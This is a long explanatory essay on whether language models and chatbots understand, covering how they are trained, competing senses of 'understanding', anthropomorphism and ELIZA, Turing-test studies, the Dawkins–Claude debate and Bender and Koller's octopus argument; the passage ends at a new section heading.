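# Anthropomorphism and the Intentional Stance in Judging Whether Language Models Understand

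## Language models and the meanings of understanding

People who use chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini often say that the program knows, thinks or understands something. *Talking About Large Language Models* (Shanahan, 2022) gives an example. Alice asks her friend Bob which country is south of Rwanda, and he says he thinks it is Burundi. Bob is often wrong about such things, so Alice also asks a chatbot, which gives the same answer. She might reasonably say that Bob and the chatbot both knew. Shanahan asks whether "know" has the same sense in the two cases.

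Everyone agrees that the answer is correct, but they disagree about what would make Alice's remark true. The disagreement has practical consequences, because a user who thinks a chatbot understands geography will trust it with the next geography question, while one who thinks it merely produced a likely string of words will check an atlas. Taking a side requires knowing roughly how a chatbot produces an answer and which of several meanings of "understands" is intended.

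### How a chatbot produces an answer

Before a language model can process text, software splits the text into tokens, which can be words, parts of words or single characters. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026), a university textbook, describes a common method called byte pair encoding. The method starts with single characters and repeatedly merges the most frequent neighbouring pair of tokens until the vocabulary reaches a chosen size. Common words end up as single tokens, while rarer words are split, so "highest" may become "high" and "est".

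The way language models receive text already affects how people judge them. Models have often miscounted the letter r in "strawberry", which looks like a very basic failure. But *Deflating Deflationism* (Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues, 2025) points out that the model may receive the word as "str", "aw" and "berry", with no direct access to the letters. The paper likens the mistake to a limit of perception rather than of thought.

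Strictly speaking, a language model is a function that takes a sequence of tokens and returns a probability for each possible next token. Given "The first person to walk on the Moon was", a good model assigns a high probability to "Neil", and then to "Armstrong". It does the same for "little star" after "Twinkle twinkle", and for "the Shire" after the start of a sentence about where Frodo Baggins went once the ring was destroyed. A reader sees a historical fact, a nursery rhyme and an event in a novel, but Shanahan points out that the model performs the same operation each time.

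A separate piece of code turns the model's probabilities into text by repeatedly picking a token, adding it to the end of the sequence and running the model again on the longer sequence. The code can always pick the most probable token, or it can sample, drawing tokens at random according to their probabilities, which gives more varied results. Lin (2026), in *Six misconceptions about large language models*, warns against confusing the distribution that a model has learned with any one sample from it. Alice saw only one sample. If she had asked again, she might have got different wording, or conceivably a different country, so a single good or bad reply is weak evidence about the model.

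A bare language model does not hold conversations either. It continues text, and in ordinary text a question is not always followed by its answer. Shanahan describes a workaround in which the developer places a hidden preface before the user's question. The preface introduces a conversation between a user and a knowledgeable AI agent, and it includes two sample questions with their answers, one about 2 + 2 and one about where Einstein was born. After this preface, the likely continuation of the user's question is an answer in the same style. Shanahan (2024), in *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"*, describes the resulting system as two loops. An inner loop samples tokens until the reply is complete, and an outer loop alternates between the user's messages and the replies.

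That whole system is the chatbot, and the language model is one component of it. In everyday speech, people don't distinguish the two and call ChatGPT a language model. The difference matters when someone says that a chatbot "remembers" them. Suppose Alice mentions Bob by name. The name becomes part of the conversation's text, which the chatbot's code passes to the model again at every turn, while the model's weights (the numbers set by training) do not change. The product may also save the name in a separate store and insert it into a later conversation. The chatbot can then remember Bob even though the language model does not.

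### Training, tools and longer tasks

Language models have from millions to more than a trillion weights, which developers set in stages. In pretraining, the model predicts the next token in existing text, often trillions of tokens of web pages, books and computer code. A training algorithm then adjusts the weights to make the actual next tokens more probable. Nobody has to label the data, because the text already contains the right answers.

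Fine-tuning continues the training on a smaller, more specific set of examples. For a chatbot, these are mostly instructions paired with good responses. Reinforcement learning then has the model produce its own responses, scores them, and makes responses like the high-scoring ones more probable. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a second model, trained on people's preferences between responses, supplies the scores. For mathematics and programming, an automatic check can supply them instead, by testing whether the solution is right or the code compiles.

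Shanahan illustrates the effect of the later training stages with an imaginary politician, Boris Frump, whom some people revere and others revile. After pretraining alone, a model might continue "Boris Frump is a" with a compliment or an insult, each equally probable. If the developer then trains it on the judgments of raters who prefer neutral language, the continuation becomes something like "a well-known politician". Shanahan treats this as a slight skewing of the same distribution. Lin stresses that fine-tuning and reinforcement learning alter the same weights that hold the model's knowledge and skills, so their effects can't be separated from a neutral core model. The two descriptions are compatible, but "it predicts the next word of text from the web" fits a freshly pretrained model much better than it fits the chatbots people actually use.

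It fits current systems even less well. Many now take images and sound as well as text. They also use tools and act over many steps, with the help of code that van Duijn and colleagues call a harness. The harness builds the model's input, runs the searches or programs that the model's output calls for, feeds the results back in and repeats until the task is finished. Lin cites GeneGPT, which connects a language model to online genetics databases. It scored 0.83 on a test of genomics questions, while language models without such tools scored between 0.00 and 0.44.

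So anyone who asks whether "it" understands should say what "it" refers to, because a chatbot that looks up a map before replying to Alice has a source of information that the bare model lacks. Philosophers have had a similar argument about people. Andy Clark and David Chalmers proposed in 1998 that a notebook someone reliably consults can count as part of that person's memory. Van Duijn and colleagues compare such a notebook to the storage that a harness adds to a language model.

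### Three things people mean by "understands"

In one common sense of the word, understanding a subject means performing appropriately across varied tasks that involve it. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021), a survey of large general-purpose models, describes a strong version of this view, called pragmatism, in which having the right verbal abilities is understanding, whatever goes on inside the system. Most research on language processing has taken a similar approach. As *The Validity of Coreference-based Evaluations of Natural Language Understanding* (2026) observes, the field has largely examined whether a system can do tasks that people believe require understanding.

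The performance has to be varied. If a chatbot answers "Burundi" to Alice's question but cannot name the country to the north of Burundi, her remark that it knew looks generous. Van Duijn and colleagues report research on a similar failure, the "reversal curse", in which models that had learned a fact in one direction often failed in the other. For example, they could name a celebrity's parent, but not the celebrity when given the parent. When the fact was in the conversation itself, the models reversed it without difficulty. So even on the performance reading, the verdict can depend on whether the model has to draw the fact from its weights or has it in the conversation.

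Judging understanding by performance also leaves people uneasy, because a student who gives the right answer may have worked out the sum or copied it. Some people therefore use "understanding" in another sense, which requires internal states that represent the subject matter and guide the output. The 2021 survey calls a view of this kind internalism. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) divides such understanding into three grades. The lowest is having a concept, meaning that the model's internal activity links the many different appearances of one thing or property. The next is keeping track of facts about the world as they change. The highest is finding a compact rule that connects many facts, so that the model no longer relies on having memorised each one.

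The requirement that the states guide the output is easy to overlook. Van Duijn and colleagues explain it with a test that psychologists give to children. Maxi puts his chocolate in a blue cupboard and leaves the room, somebody moves it to a green one, and the child has to say where Maxi will look. Researchers can train a small classifier, called a probe, to read from a model's internal activity where Maxi believes the chocolate is. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but not that the model uses it. To test that, researchers have to change the internal state and see whether the answer changes too. If they shift Maxi's encoded belief from the blue cupboard to the green one, the model should now say that he will look in the green one. This is the strongest kind of evidence, but van Duijn and colleagues find it scarce, partly because it requires access to a model's weights.

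Other people use "understanding" to mean the conscious experience of grasping a meaning, as when a sentence in a foreign language suddenly makes sense. *Do Zombies Understand?* (2024) identifies a long line of work that requires subjective experience for understanding, as well as accurate performance. (A zombie, in philosophy, is an imaginary being that behaves just like a person but experiences nothing.) Under this definition, the question about Alice's chatbot becomes a question about machine consciousness. Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026) note in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* that there is no generally accepted theory of machine consciousness.

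There are good reasons to keep that question separate. Experience and ability seem to be separable. Van Duijn and colleagues remark that most animals do poorly on tests of reading other minds or monitoring their own thinking, yet are plausibly sentient. *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) reports the philosopher Anders Søgaard's argument that people's own understanding of language can be unconscious, so consciousness cannot be necessary for it. One might reply that unconscious understanding only counts as understanding because it belongs to a creature that is conscious at other times. Even so, the two questions require different evidence. Finding a map of central Africa inside a language model with a probe would be evidence of what the model represents, but not, by itself, of whether the model experiences anything.

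Experts have also answered questions about understanding and consciousness differently. In a 2022 survey of language processing researchers, cited by van Duijn and colleagues, about half agreed that a model trained only on text could understand language in some non-trivial sense. In a 2020 survey of professional philosophers, cited by Freire and colleagues, 3.39% accepted or leaned towards the view that the AI systems of the time were conscious. The surveys covered different groups in different years, so the gap between the figures means little, but they seem to address different questions.

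### Anthropomorphism and the opposite error

Anthropomorphism is the attribution of human mental states or capacities to something that is not human. Children do this with clouds, and Alice may be doing it with her chatbot. Authors disagree about whether the word implies a mistake. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (2024) lists anthropomorphism among cognitive biases, although the definition it quotes, from the psychologist Nicholas Epley and colleagues, describes only a tendency to see human-like characteristics in the behaviour of non-human agents. Freire and colleagues define it as an attribution that may or may not be warranted. The neutral definition suits this subject better, because under the other, calling Alice's remark anthropomorphic would assume that the chatbot did not know.

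The opposite error is to deny that something has a capacity only because it is not human. The primatologist Frans de Waal called this anthropodenial when people did it to animals. *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (Millière and Rathkopf, 2024) describes two ways researchers can do it to language models. One is to treat every failed test as proof that the capacity is missing, even though something incidental to the capacity may have caused the failure. In research the paper discusses, Jennifer Hu and Michael Frank tested whether models track English grammar. They could ask a model which sentence was better, "Every child has studied" or "Every child have studied", or they could compare the probabilities it assigned to the two. Comparing probabilities often gave better results. Judging a sentence explicitly was an additional demand, so a model could fail the test even if it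 tracked the grammar.

Comparisons between people and language models can mislead when the two take a test under different conditions. One study found that people beat language models at matching verbs to distant subjects in deeply nested sentences, but the people had received instructions, training and feedback, and the models had received none. When Andrew Lampinen added a few examples to the models' input, the models did as well as the people or better.

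The other error Millière and Rathkopf describe is dismissing a method because humans do not use it. A model that has only memorised a table of sums is not competent at addition, because it will fail on sums outside the table. But they hold that a model that has found a general procedure is competent, even if humans do not add that way. This argument is strongest if understanding means performance or internal representation. Someone who thinks understanding requires conscious experience can accept the whole argument and still deny that the model understands anything.

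Grzankowski and colleagues distinguish deflationism, the view that all attributions of mental states to language models are misplaced, from inflationism, the view that at least some are accurate. Many writers are deflationists about some capacities and inflationists about others, and Grzankowski and colleagues themselves are more willing to grant that a chatbot has beliefs than that it has conscious experience. Another option is the intentional stance, the philosopher Daniel Dennett's strategy of predicting a system's behavior by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. Shanahan accepts Alice's remark on those terms, as a casual and useful way of talking, but denies that a simple chatbot like hers really has beliefs.

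## Why fluent language makes people see a mind

People credited chatbots with understanding in the 1960s, decades before large language models existed. The first program to get this reaction followed rules simple enough for a person to apply with pencil and paper.

### ELIZA

Joseph Weizenbaum wrote ELIZA, the first chatbot, at MIT between 1964 and 1966. According to IEEE Spectrum's *Why People Demanded Privacy to Confide in the World's First Chatbot*, he named it after Eliza Doolittle, the flower seller in *Pygmalion* who learns to speak like a lady. Users typed on a typewriter connected to a computer, which typed its replies on the same machine. The best-known script, or set of rules, imitated a Rogerian psychotherapist, the kind who mostly turns a patient's remarks into questions.

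Weizenbaum (1966) explained how his program ELIZA produced a reply. It searched the user's sentence for keywords and swapped pronouns along the way, so that "my" became "your" and "you" became "I". Each keyword had templates that cut the sentence into pieces, and each template had ready-made replies that reused some of those pieces. The largest dictionary Weizenbaum had tried contained about 50 keywords.

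Suppose a user types "You are very helpful". The program finds the keyword "you" and replaces it with "I", which gives "I are very helpful". It first tries a template containing "I remind you of", which doesn't fit. It then tries one that matches "I are" with anything before or after it, which fits and isolates "very helpful". The program adds those words to the template's reply, "What makes you think I am", and types "What makes you think I am very helpful". The next time this template fits, the program uses the next reply on its list. None of these steps depends on what "helpful" means, so a nonsense word would have worked just as well.

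Some replies look more perceptive. The user's sentence "I know everybody laughed at me" contains two keywords, "I" and "everybody", and the program uses the one with the higher rank. Weizenbaum ranked "everybody" higher because people who talk in such general terms often have one person or event in mind, so the program replies, "Who in particular are you thinking of". Weizenbaum, not the program, made this shrewd guess about people when he wrote the script.

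The program could also bring up something from earlier in the conversation. When "my" was the highest-ranked keyword in a sentence, it stored a reworded copy of that sentence. In Weizenbaum's sample conversation, a user mentions early on that her boyfriend "made me come here". Much later she types only "Bullies", and the program prints a question about whether the two are connected. It printed the stored sentence because "Bullies" contained no keyword, but the question reads like a therapist's insight.

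Weizenbaum reported that some users were very hard to convince that ELIZA was not human. He thought that casting the program as a therapist contributed to this. If a patient mentions a long boat ride and the psychiatrist says "Tell me about boats", the patient assumes that the psychiatrist has a reason for asking, not that he has never heard of boats. ELIZA's users likewise assumed that its replies had a purpose. Weizenbaum described the knowledge and insight they saw in those replies as the users' own contribution to the conversation.

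In his 1976 book *Computer Power and Human Reason*, Weizenbaum recalled that his secretary, who had watched him work on the program for months, asked him to leave the room after a few exchanges with it. In a later version of the story by Richard Wallace, which Seton Hill University reproduces, she was outraged to learn that Weizenbaum could read the logs. In both versions, she treated the conversation as private even though she knew she was talking to a program.

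People now call this reaction the ELIZA effect, which Freire and colleagues define as reading more understanding, empathy or intelligence into a program than its mechanisms justify. Weizenbaum did not think the conversations showed understanding. His test was whether a listener could draw valid conclusions from what somebody told it. If a man says he is not married and later mentions his wife, a listener who understands might infer that he is widowed or divorced. ELIZA could not do this because it discarded almost everything users typed.

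### Why people see minds in things

People can see a mind in something that uses no language. In 1944 the psychologists Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel showed students a short film in which two triangles and a circle move around a box with an opening in its side. They asked one group of 34 simply to write down what happened. All but one described living characters rather than shapes, and typical accounts included a chase, a fight and an escape.

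Freire and colleagues describe an evolutionary explanation from the psychologist Justin Barrett, who proposed that people have an overactive mechanism for detecting agents. Our ancestors would have lost only a few seconds by mistaking a bush in the wind for a predator, but they could have died if they missed a real one. A detector that often raised false alarms would therefore have helped them survive.

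That explains a general tendency, but people don't see minds everywhere. In 2007 Nicholas Epley, Adam Waytz and John Cacioppo proposed three factors that make anthropomorphism more or less likely, and all three apply to chatbots.

"On Seeing Human: A Three-Factor Theory of Anthropomorphism" calls one factor elicited agent knowledge. People know more about being human than about being anything else, so this knowledge comes to mind first when something unfamiliar behaves in a recognisable way. A chatbot produces sentences, which until recently only people did, and few users know enough about token probabilities to explain them another way. Freire and colleagues suggest that grammar adds to the effect, since "ChatGPT says that Paris is the capital of France" has the same form as a sentence about a person speaking.

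Another factor is effectance motivation, the desire to explain and predict the things one has to deal with. When a chatbot gives a useless answer, a user who thinks "it misunderstood my question" has a reason to rephrase it. "The sampled continuation was unhelpful" may be more accurate, but it doesn't help the user much.

The remaining factor is sociality motivation, the desire for company. It predicts that lonely people will anthropomorphise more. A chatbot will reply to them at any hour, usually warmly.

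Loneliness has nothing to do with whether a chatbot understands, but the desire to predict what it will do has some connection to whether it understands. A user who credits the chatbot with knowledge it lacks will sooner or later get a wrong answer and may notice.

People can also treat a computer socially without believing that it has a mind. In 2000 Clifford Nass and Youngme Moon reviewed experiments on this, including one in which people worked with a computer and then rated its performance. Participants gave kinder ratings when the same computer asked for them than when a different computer did, as though they were being polite, but afterwards they denied that they would do this. Nass and Moon concluded that people apply social rules to computers mindlessly, out of habit. They argued that this is not anthropomorphism, because the participants did not think the computer had feelings. Thanking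 a chatbot, or even confiding in it, is therefore weak evidence of what someone believes about it.

### Which features of a chatbot's language matter

Freire and colleagues compare the effect of chatbot language to pareidolia, as when people see faces in clouds. They call it linguistic pareidolia and suggest that coherence, self-reference, emotional expression and apparent responsiveness trigger it. Capraro (2026), in *LLMorphism*, likewise thinks it plausible that people use a rule of thumb that fluent, responsive language has a mind behind it. Both explanations are proposals, and neither paper measures the effect of any one feature.

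In 2025, Lujain Ibrahim and colleagues looked for 14 human-like behaviours of this kind in long conversations between chatbots and simulated users. The chatbots often used first-person pronouns and expressed empathy or approval, and most of the behaviours first appeared only after several turns. In a further study with 1,101 people, the behaviours predicted how human-like users found a chatbot. A single question and answer may therefore give a poor idea of the impression a long conversation makes. Because the result concerns the behaviours together, it doesn't show how much the word "I" contributes alone.

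There is more direct evidence for responsiveness from five experiments that Louis Longin and colleagues published in *Cognition* in October 2026. They recruited 1,092 people in the UK. According to SciTechDaily, some participants read short scenarios about an artificial agent that reacted more or less strongly to sounds or to other people's emotions, while others read the same scenarios about a human. Participants then rated how conscious, or how aware of its surroundings, the character was. They gave more responsive characters higher ratings, whether the character was human or artificial.

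But the ratings depended heavily on the word used. Participants rated even the most responsive AI as less conscious than the least responsive human. The gap was much smaller for "aware", although humans still scored higher at the upper levels of responsiveness (Exame, 2026). "Aware" can mean only that something detects and reacts to its surroundings, while "conscious" more strongly suggests experience. Ophelia Deroy, one of the researchers, said that people may use mental terms for AI only because they lack better words.

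The experiments did not test the word "understands". People might treat it like "aware" if they take it to describe what a system can do, or like "conscious" if they take it as a claim about inner experience. Alice might mean either. The participants also read about an agent instead of talking to one, so we can't tell from the results what people would say after weeks of using a chatbot.

### What surveys find

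An earlier survey, published by Clara Colombatto and Stephen Fleming in 2024, seems at first to contradict Longin's team. Of 300 US adults asked about ChatGPT, 67% allowed at least some possibility that it had experiences, and people who used it more often tended to attribute more to it. A more recent survey in 70 countries found that one person in three had at some point believed their chatbot was conscious or sentient, according to Antena 3's *Unul dintre cei mai celebri atei din lume crede acum că AI-ul*, which cites The Guardian.

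These figures are compatible because the questions were so different. Someone who thinks there is a 2% chance that ChatGPT experiences anything counts toward the 67%. That person has probably never believed that it was conscious, and would rate it far below any human in Longin's scenarios. Reports that "most people think AI is conscious" usually omit this distinction.

A 2025 follow-up by Colombatto, Jonathan Birch and Fleming comes closer to the question of understanding. They asked 410 people to rate a language model's mental capacities, then let them revise their answers in a decision task after seeing the model's advice. People who credited the model with more intelligence, including abilities such as reasoning and planning, took its advice more often. Those who credited it with a greater capacity for experience did not, and if anything took it less often. Alice's trust in the chatbot's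 geography probably depends more on how competent she thinks it is than on whether she thinks it has feelings. Most of the other research is about consciousness, personality or whether a text came from a human, so it can't simply stand in for research on understanding.

Nautilus' *We Attribute Personalities to Chatbots, Even When We Know Better* (2026) describes a 2026 study by Sophie Körner and colleagues in which seventy people and seven chatbots filled in personality questionnaires and wrote short descriptions of themselves in German. Ten people and six chatbots then read the texts, rated the writers' personalities and guessed which writers were human. The human judges picked up traits such as openness and conscientiousness from the chatbots' texts, and readers attributed personality even to texts they knew came from an AI. The human judges correctly told human from chatbot texts about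 83% of the time, compared with 67% for the chatbot judges.

### Turing tests

People have done much worse at telling machines from humans in Turing tests. In 1950, Alan Turing proposed replacing the question "Can machines think?" with a game in which a judge exchanges text with a person and a machine and tries to work out which is which. Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen first reported in 2025 that a language model had passed a version with five-minute conversations, and the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* published an extended study in 2026. *Modern AI is often judged to be more human than actual humans* (Dolan, 2026) reports that the first two experiments recruited 126 students and 158 people from an online platform, while a third recruited another 205 people and allowed fifteen minutes.

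| System | Instructions | Minutes | Judges who chose it as the human |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | Persona | 5 | 73% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B | Persona | 5 | 56% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B | No persona | 5 | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 | No persona | 5 | 36% |
| ELIZA | Its script | 5 | 23% |
| GPT-4o | No persona | 5 | 21% |
| GPT-5 | Persona | 15 | 59% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B | Persona | 15 | 56% |
| ELIZA | Its script | 15 | 17% |

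Judges picked GPT-4.5 as the human 73% of the time, far more often than they picked the actual human. If they could not tell the two apart, the figure would be about 50%. The model had been given instructions to play an introverted young person who knew internet culture and slang. Without those instructions, judges picked it as the human 36% of the time.

The judges mostly made small talk, and they tended to take typos, gaps in knowledge and an informal tone as signs of a person. Bergen says in UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans* that the test increasingly measures humanlikeness rather than the kind of reasoning he thinks Turing had in mind. A model that knows the capital of every country may do better on the test if it fails to name a few. Passing still matters to anyone worried about fraud, or about what Daniel Dennett called counterfeit people.

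Segersven and Henttonen (2026), in *Cultural Competence in Context*, expected a model to fail in Finnish, because there is less Finnish text to train on and everyday Finnish differs a good deal from written Finnish. They gave ChatGPT 5.2 the instructions that human players received and had it write its own role prompt. In 36 games, the judges' final decision was right in 17, wrong in 16 and undecided in three.

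That is almost exactly chance, but 36 games is a small sample. The judges' average score was 0.03 on a scale from −1 (always wrong) to 1 (always right). Because scores varied so much between judges, the true average could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.3 to almost 0.4. Finnish judges might therefore have a moderate ability to spot the model that the experiment was too small to detect. The model passed if judges did not do significantly better than chance, which is easier to achieve with a small sample.

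In 58 of the 178 rounds of questioning, the judges relied mainly on style, often on colloquial Finnish. One pointed to a missing comma and a word like "gonna". Their idea of how machines write was out of date, and in these rounds they were wrong more often than right. They did somewhat better when they relied on signs of a personal life, such as memories and tastes.

The gap between these results and the 83% in Körner's study probably comes from how the experiments were set up. Her chatbots wrote descriptions of themselves without being told to play a human character, and their texts tended to be longer and stiffer than people's. When the researchers compared texts of similar length, the human judges did worse. The Finnish experiment matched the length of the replies from the start.

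The philosophers Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever claim, as Freire and colleagues report, that ELIZA soon stops seeming like a speaker while language models continue to seem like one. ELIZA's scores of 23% and 17% in these tests fit that claim, as does GPT-5's 59% after fifteen minutes. Freire and colleagues reply that better performance might only make the ELIZA effect stronger.

Turing tests don't show whether people attribute understanding to machines, because a judge who picks GPT-4.5 as the human mistakenly believes that a person is typing. A passing score means only that judges failed to identify the machine from a few minutes of text. Alice, by contrast, knows that she is talking to a chatbot and still says that it knows geography.

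### Richard Dawkins and Claude

In May 2026 the evolutionary biologist Richard Dawkins, a well-known sceptic, inferred a mind from fluent text even though he knew he was talking to a machine. *When Dawkins met Claude* (Dawkins, 2026) describes his conversations with Anthropic's chatbot, which he called Claudia. Olson (2026), in *AI's Next Move Is Convincing Us Claude Has Feelings*, reports that Dawkins talked to it for three days and showed it his unpublished novel. He found its response "so subtle, so sensitive, so intelligent" that he was moved to tell it that it was conscious, even if it didn't know it. Koplin and Moss (2026), in *Is Richard Dawkins right about Claude?*, point out that Dawkins's essay as a whole did not claim certainty.

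The case fits the psychology well, because the chatbot talked about itself in the first person, responded over many turns and praised a book that Dawkins cared about. But Dawkins also had an argument. ThePrint reports that he had wanted to call the essay "If my friend Claudia is not conscious, then what the hell is consciousness for?" If a machine can write poems and discuss a novel without consciousness, it becomes harder to say what consciousness added when it evolved in animals. Although this argument can be answered, Dawkins's enjoyment of the compliments doesn't refute it.

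He concluded from Claude's comments on his novel that Claude understood it, and from this understanding that Claude was conscious. Why Evolution Is True's *Dawkins* (2026), a post on the biologist Jerry Coyne's blog, disputes the second inference. It argues that the chess computer Deep Blue did something equivalent to intelligent thought, but that nobody would call it conscious. Someone could accept this argument and still think that Claude understood the novel.

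Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, objected to the evidence. Marcus, in *Richard Dawkins and The Claude Delusion*, argued that Dawkins had not considered how the chatbot's remarks came about. Claude had written that the conversation felt engaging, and Marcus regarded this as mimicry of how people talk, not a report of an inner state. Similar outputs can come from very different processes. (Capraro worries about the same mistake in reverse, in which people notice that chatbots talk like humans and conclude that humans think like chatbots.)

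Dawkins also proposed a test in which the longer and more searching the questioning a machine can undergo while still seeming human, the more confident we should be that it is conscious. Defector's *The Claude Delusion* replies that Claude did not pass, since Dawkins never came to believe it was human. Even if Claude had passed, the test would work only if a conscious system were much more likely than an unconscious one to sustain a long and convincing conversation, which his critics deny.

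### From a biased belief to a false one

Many of Dawkins's critics accused him of anthropomorphism and made no further argument. But a bias that explains why someone holds a belief doesn't make the belief false. A person who jumps at every rustling bush will sometimes jump at a real predator. If people would say that a chatbot understands them whether or not it does, their saying so is poor evidence either way.

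Whatever impression ELIZA gave its users, Weizenbaum could show that it did not understand "helpful" by pointing to the rule that copied the word into the reply. He remarked that a program loses its magic once somebody explains it, and the observer thinks "I could have written that". Nobody can say this about a large language model. Its developers know how they trained it, but its procedures are spread over billions of weights that no one wrote by hand.

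Bias can also lead people to believe that a chatbot is not conscious. In a study by Longin and colleagues, participants rated an AI as less conscious than a human who behaved identically. The researchers described this result in terms of essentialism, the tendency to judge a thing by its kind. The lower ratings may be reasonable, since people have other grounds for thinking that humans are conscious, but they may also be anthropodenial. Bias alone can't refute a belief, because it could then refute both "the chatbot is conscious" and "the chatbot is not conscious," and one of them must be true.

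When people see a mind behind words, they are nearly always right, because nearly everything that has ever talked to them was a person. But fluent language is a less reliable sign of a mind now that language models produce it too.

### How much fluency is worth as evidence

Descartes, as Freire and colleagues recount, thought that the appropriate use of words in endlessly varied circumstances was the only reliable outward sign of thought. For three centuries nothing contradicted him. Bayes' rule gives a way to work out how much the sign is worth now. It multiplies the odds before seeing the evidence by a ratio that compares how probable the evidence is under each hypothesis:

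odds after = odds before × P(fluent replies if it understands) / P(fluent replies if it does not)

All the numbers that follow are invented. "Understands" here has the sense that requires internal representation. (On the performance reading, good replies are part of understanding, and the calculation doesn't apply in the same way.)

Imagine someone in 1950 who receives typed replies from an unknown source and thinks there is a 10% chance (odds of 1 to 9) that it understands them. The probability of fluent replies is 0.9 if it does but only 0.001 if it doesn't, because no machine of the time could produce them. The ratio is 0.9 / 0.001 = 900, so a fluent conversation raises the odds to 100 to 1, or about 99%, and it is sensible to conclude that there is a mind at the other end.

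Now suppose that the source may be a language model. It is trained to produce text like people's, so fluent replies might have a probability of 0.8 even without understanding. The ratio falls to 0.9 / 0.8 = 1.125, and the odds rise only to 1 to 8, a probability of about 11%. The conversation may feel as convincing as it would have in 1950, but it raises the probability by only about one percentage point. Remarks about feelings are weak evidence for the same reason. The training text includes many people saying that they enjoyed a conversation, so a chatbot is likely to produce such a sentence whether or not it enjoys anything.

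In this calculation, fluency is still weak evidence for understanding. It raised the probability slightly, and someone who began at 60% would end slightly above 60%. The result depends on the 0.8, the probability of fluent conversation without understanding, and people disagree about that number. A deflationist thinks that training on enough text can produce fluent conversation without any understanding. An inflationist may reply that a few sentences are easy to produce, but that hours of relevant, consistent conversation are hard to produce without keeping track of the subject. If that reply is right, and the probability of such a conversation without understanding is 0.1, the ratio is 9 and the result is 50%.

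Better evidence would be behavior that training on human text is unlikely to produce without understanding. Weizenbaum's test could provide it. Alice could invent a continent, describe which of its countries border each other, and ask the chatbot for a route between two of them that avoids a third. Suppose the chatbot has a 0.7 probability of answering correctly if it understands the description and 0.1 if it doesn't. One correct answer would then raise the probability that it understands from 11%, the estimate after accounting for fluency, to about 47%. A correct answer about a second invented continent would raise it to about 86% if the two answers count as independent evidence.

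## The case that attributing understanding is a mistake

To show that Alice's chatbot doesn't understand geography, a deflationist has to name something that understanding requires and the chatbot lacks. The fact that people tend to see minds everywhere doesn't settle the question. The best-known critics all say the chatbot lacks a link between words and the world, but they disagree about why the link is missing and whether anyone could supply it.

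### Form without meaning

Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, argued that a system trained only on text has no way to learn what the text means. (NLU stands for natural language understanding.) They define form as any observable realisation of language, such as marks on a page, bytes in a file or movements of the mouth. A communicative intent is what a speaker wants to convey or bring about, and it concerns something outside language. Someone who says "Open the window!" has an actual window in mind. Meaning is the relation between the two:

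M ⊆ E × I

Here E is the set of expressions and I is the set of communicative intents, so M is a set of pairs (e, i) in which the expression e can evoke the intent i. Understanding an expression means recovering i from e. Bender and Koller also recognise a standing meaning, which an expression keeps from one use to the next. This too has to connect with the world, because there must be some way to test whether a sentence is true.

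Bender and Koller argue that a model trained only on text can't learn M, however much text it is trained on, because the text contains only the e of each pair and nothing in it indicates which i goes with which e. They define a language model as any system trained only to predict strings, so they meant the conclusion to hold for later and larger models too.

They illustrate it with a story in which two English speakers, A and B, live alone on separate islands and send each other messages through an underwater cable. An octopus, O, taps the cable. He is extremely intelligent and very good at statistics, but he knows no English and has never seen the islands. He listens until he can predict B's replies very accurately. Then he cuts the cable and answers A in B's place.

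At first O can pass as B, because A and B mostly chatted about their days and he can produce similar messages. Then A invents a coconut catapult, sends instructions for building one and asks what B thinks. O doesn't know what "rope" and "coconut" refer to. But he has noticed that they occur in similar places to "nail" and "mango", and that B often answered messages of this kind with "Cool idea, great job!" He sends that, and A may well be satisfied. Finally an angry bear chases A, who grabs some sticks and asks how to make a weapon. To help her, O would have to connect the words with real sticks and a real bear. Bender and Koller think his reply would reveal that he isn't B.

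Bender and Koller put A's last question to GPT-2, an early language model, which replied "You're not going to get away with this!" Chatbots now handle such questions far better, which is evidence against the prediction that a system like O would fail at this point. The Turing tests that chatbots have passed are weaker evidence, since the judges mostly made small talk, which Bender and Koller expected O to manage.

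Bender and Koller expected O to fail because people constantly form new intents, so O would need to memorise infinitely many replies. But a learner might find general rules that cover new cases, as a child does with addition, without memorising everything or grasping meanings in Bender and Koller's sense. We can only find out how far actual models do this by studying them.

To show more clearly what the training data leave out, Bender and Koller also imagine a model that has read all the Java code on GitHub, but has never seen what any program does with an input, and is then asked to run a program. They admit that this is ridiculously unfair, and that is their point, since the text of a program doesn't include what happens when it runs. Colleagues objected that some of the code on GitHub consists of unit tests, which state the output a program should give for a certain input. Bender and Koller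 concede that a learner could get some meaning from those tests if its developers equipped it to recognise them. They make a similar concession about text that comes with other data, such as photographs.

These concessions matter more now than in 2020. Images, automatic checks of code and people's ratings of replies all give a model some information beyond the text. A chatbot trained with all of these is not a language model in Bender and Koller's sense, so their argument doesn't show that it can't learn meaning. They could still say that it gets far less of this information than a child does. They cite a report that Dutch-speaking children who chose to watch German television didn't learn German from it, and studies that link toddlers' vocabulary to moments when child and caregiver attend to the same thing.

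*On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (Bender, Gebru and colleagues, 2021) gave this view its slogan, "stochastic parrots", where "stochastic" means governed by chance. The paper describes a language model as "haphazardly stitching together sequences of linguistic forms" according to their probabilities, without reference to meaning. It argues that the coherence readers find in the output is "in the eye of the beholder". When people read something, they form a partial picture of the writer, including what the writer believes and intends, and interpret the words accordingly. They do the same with a model's output, although nobody with beliefs and intentions wrote it.

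ELIZA's users fit this account very well. But concluding from it that readers of a modern chatbot are under an illusion requires assuming that the model contributes no meaning of its own, which is the point in dispute. The word "haphazardly" also fits current models poorly. Shanahan, himself a critic, denies that models cut and paste fragments of their training text. In his example, a prompt follows "brink, brank" with "brunk" and "spliffy, splaffy" with "spluffy", then gives "crick, crack". The likely continuation is "cruck", which a model can reach by completing the pattern. *Large Language Models* (Van Dijk, Kouwenhoven and colleagues, 2023) adds that models come to represent grammatical structure and relations between word meanings without being explicitly trained to. Bender and Koller could accept all of this, because relations among words still count as form under their definition.

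### Meaning from other words, reference from other people

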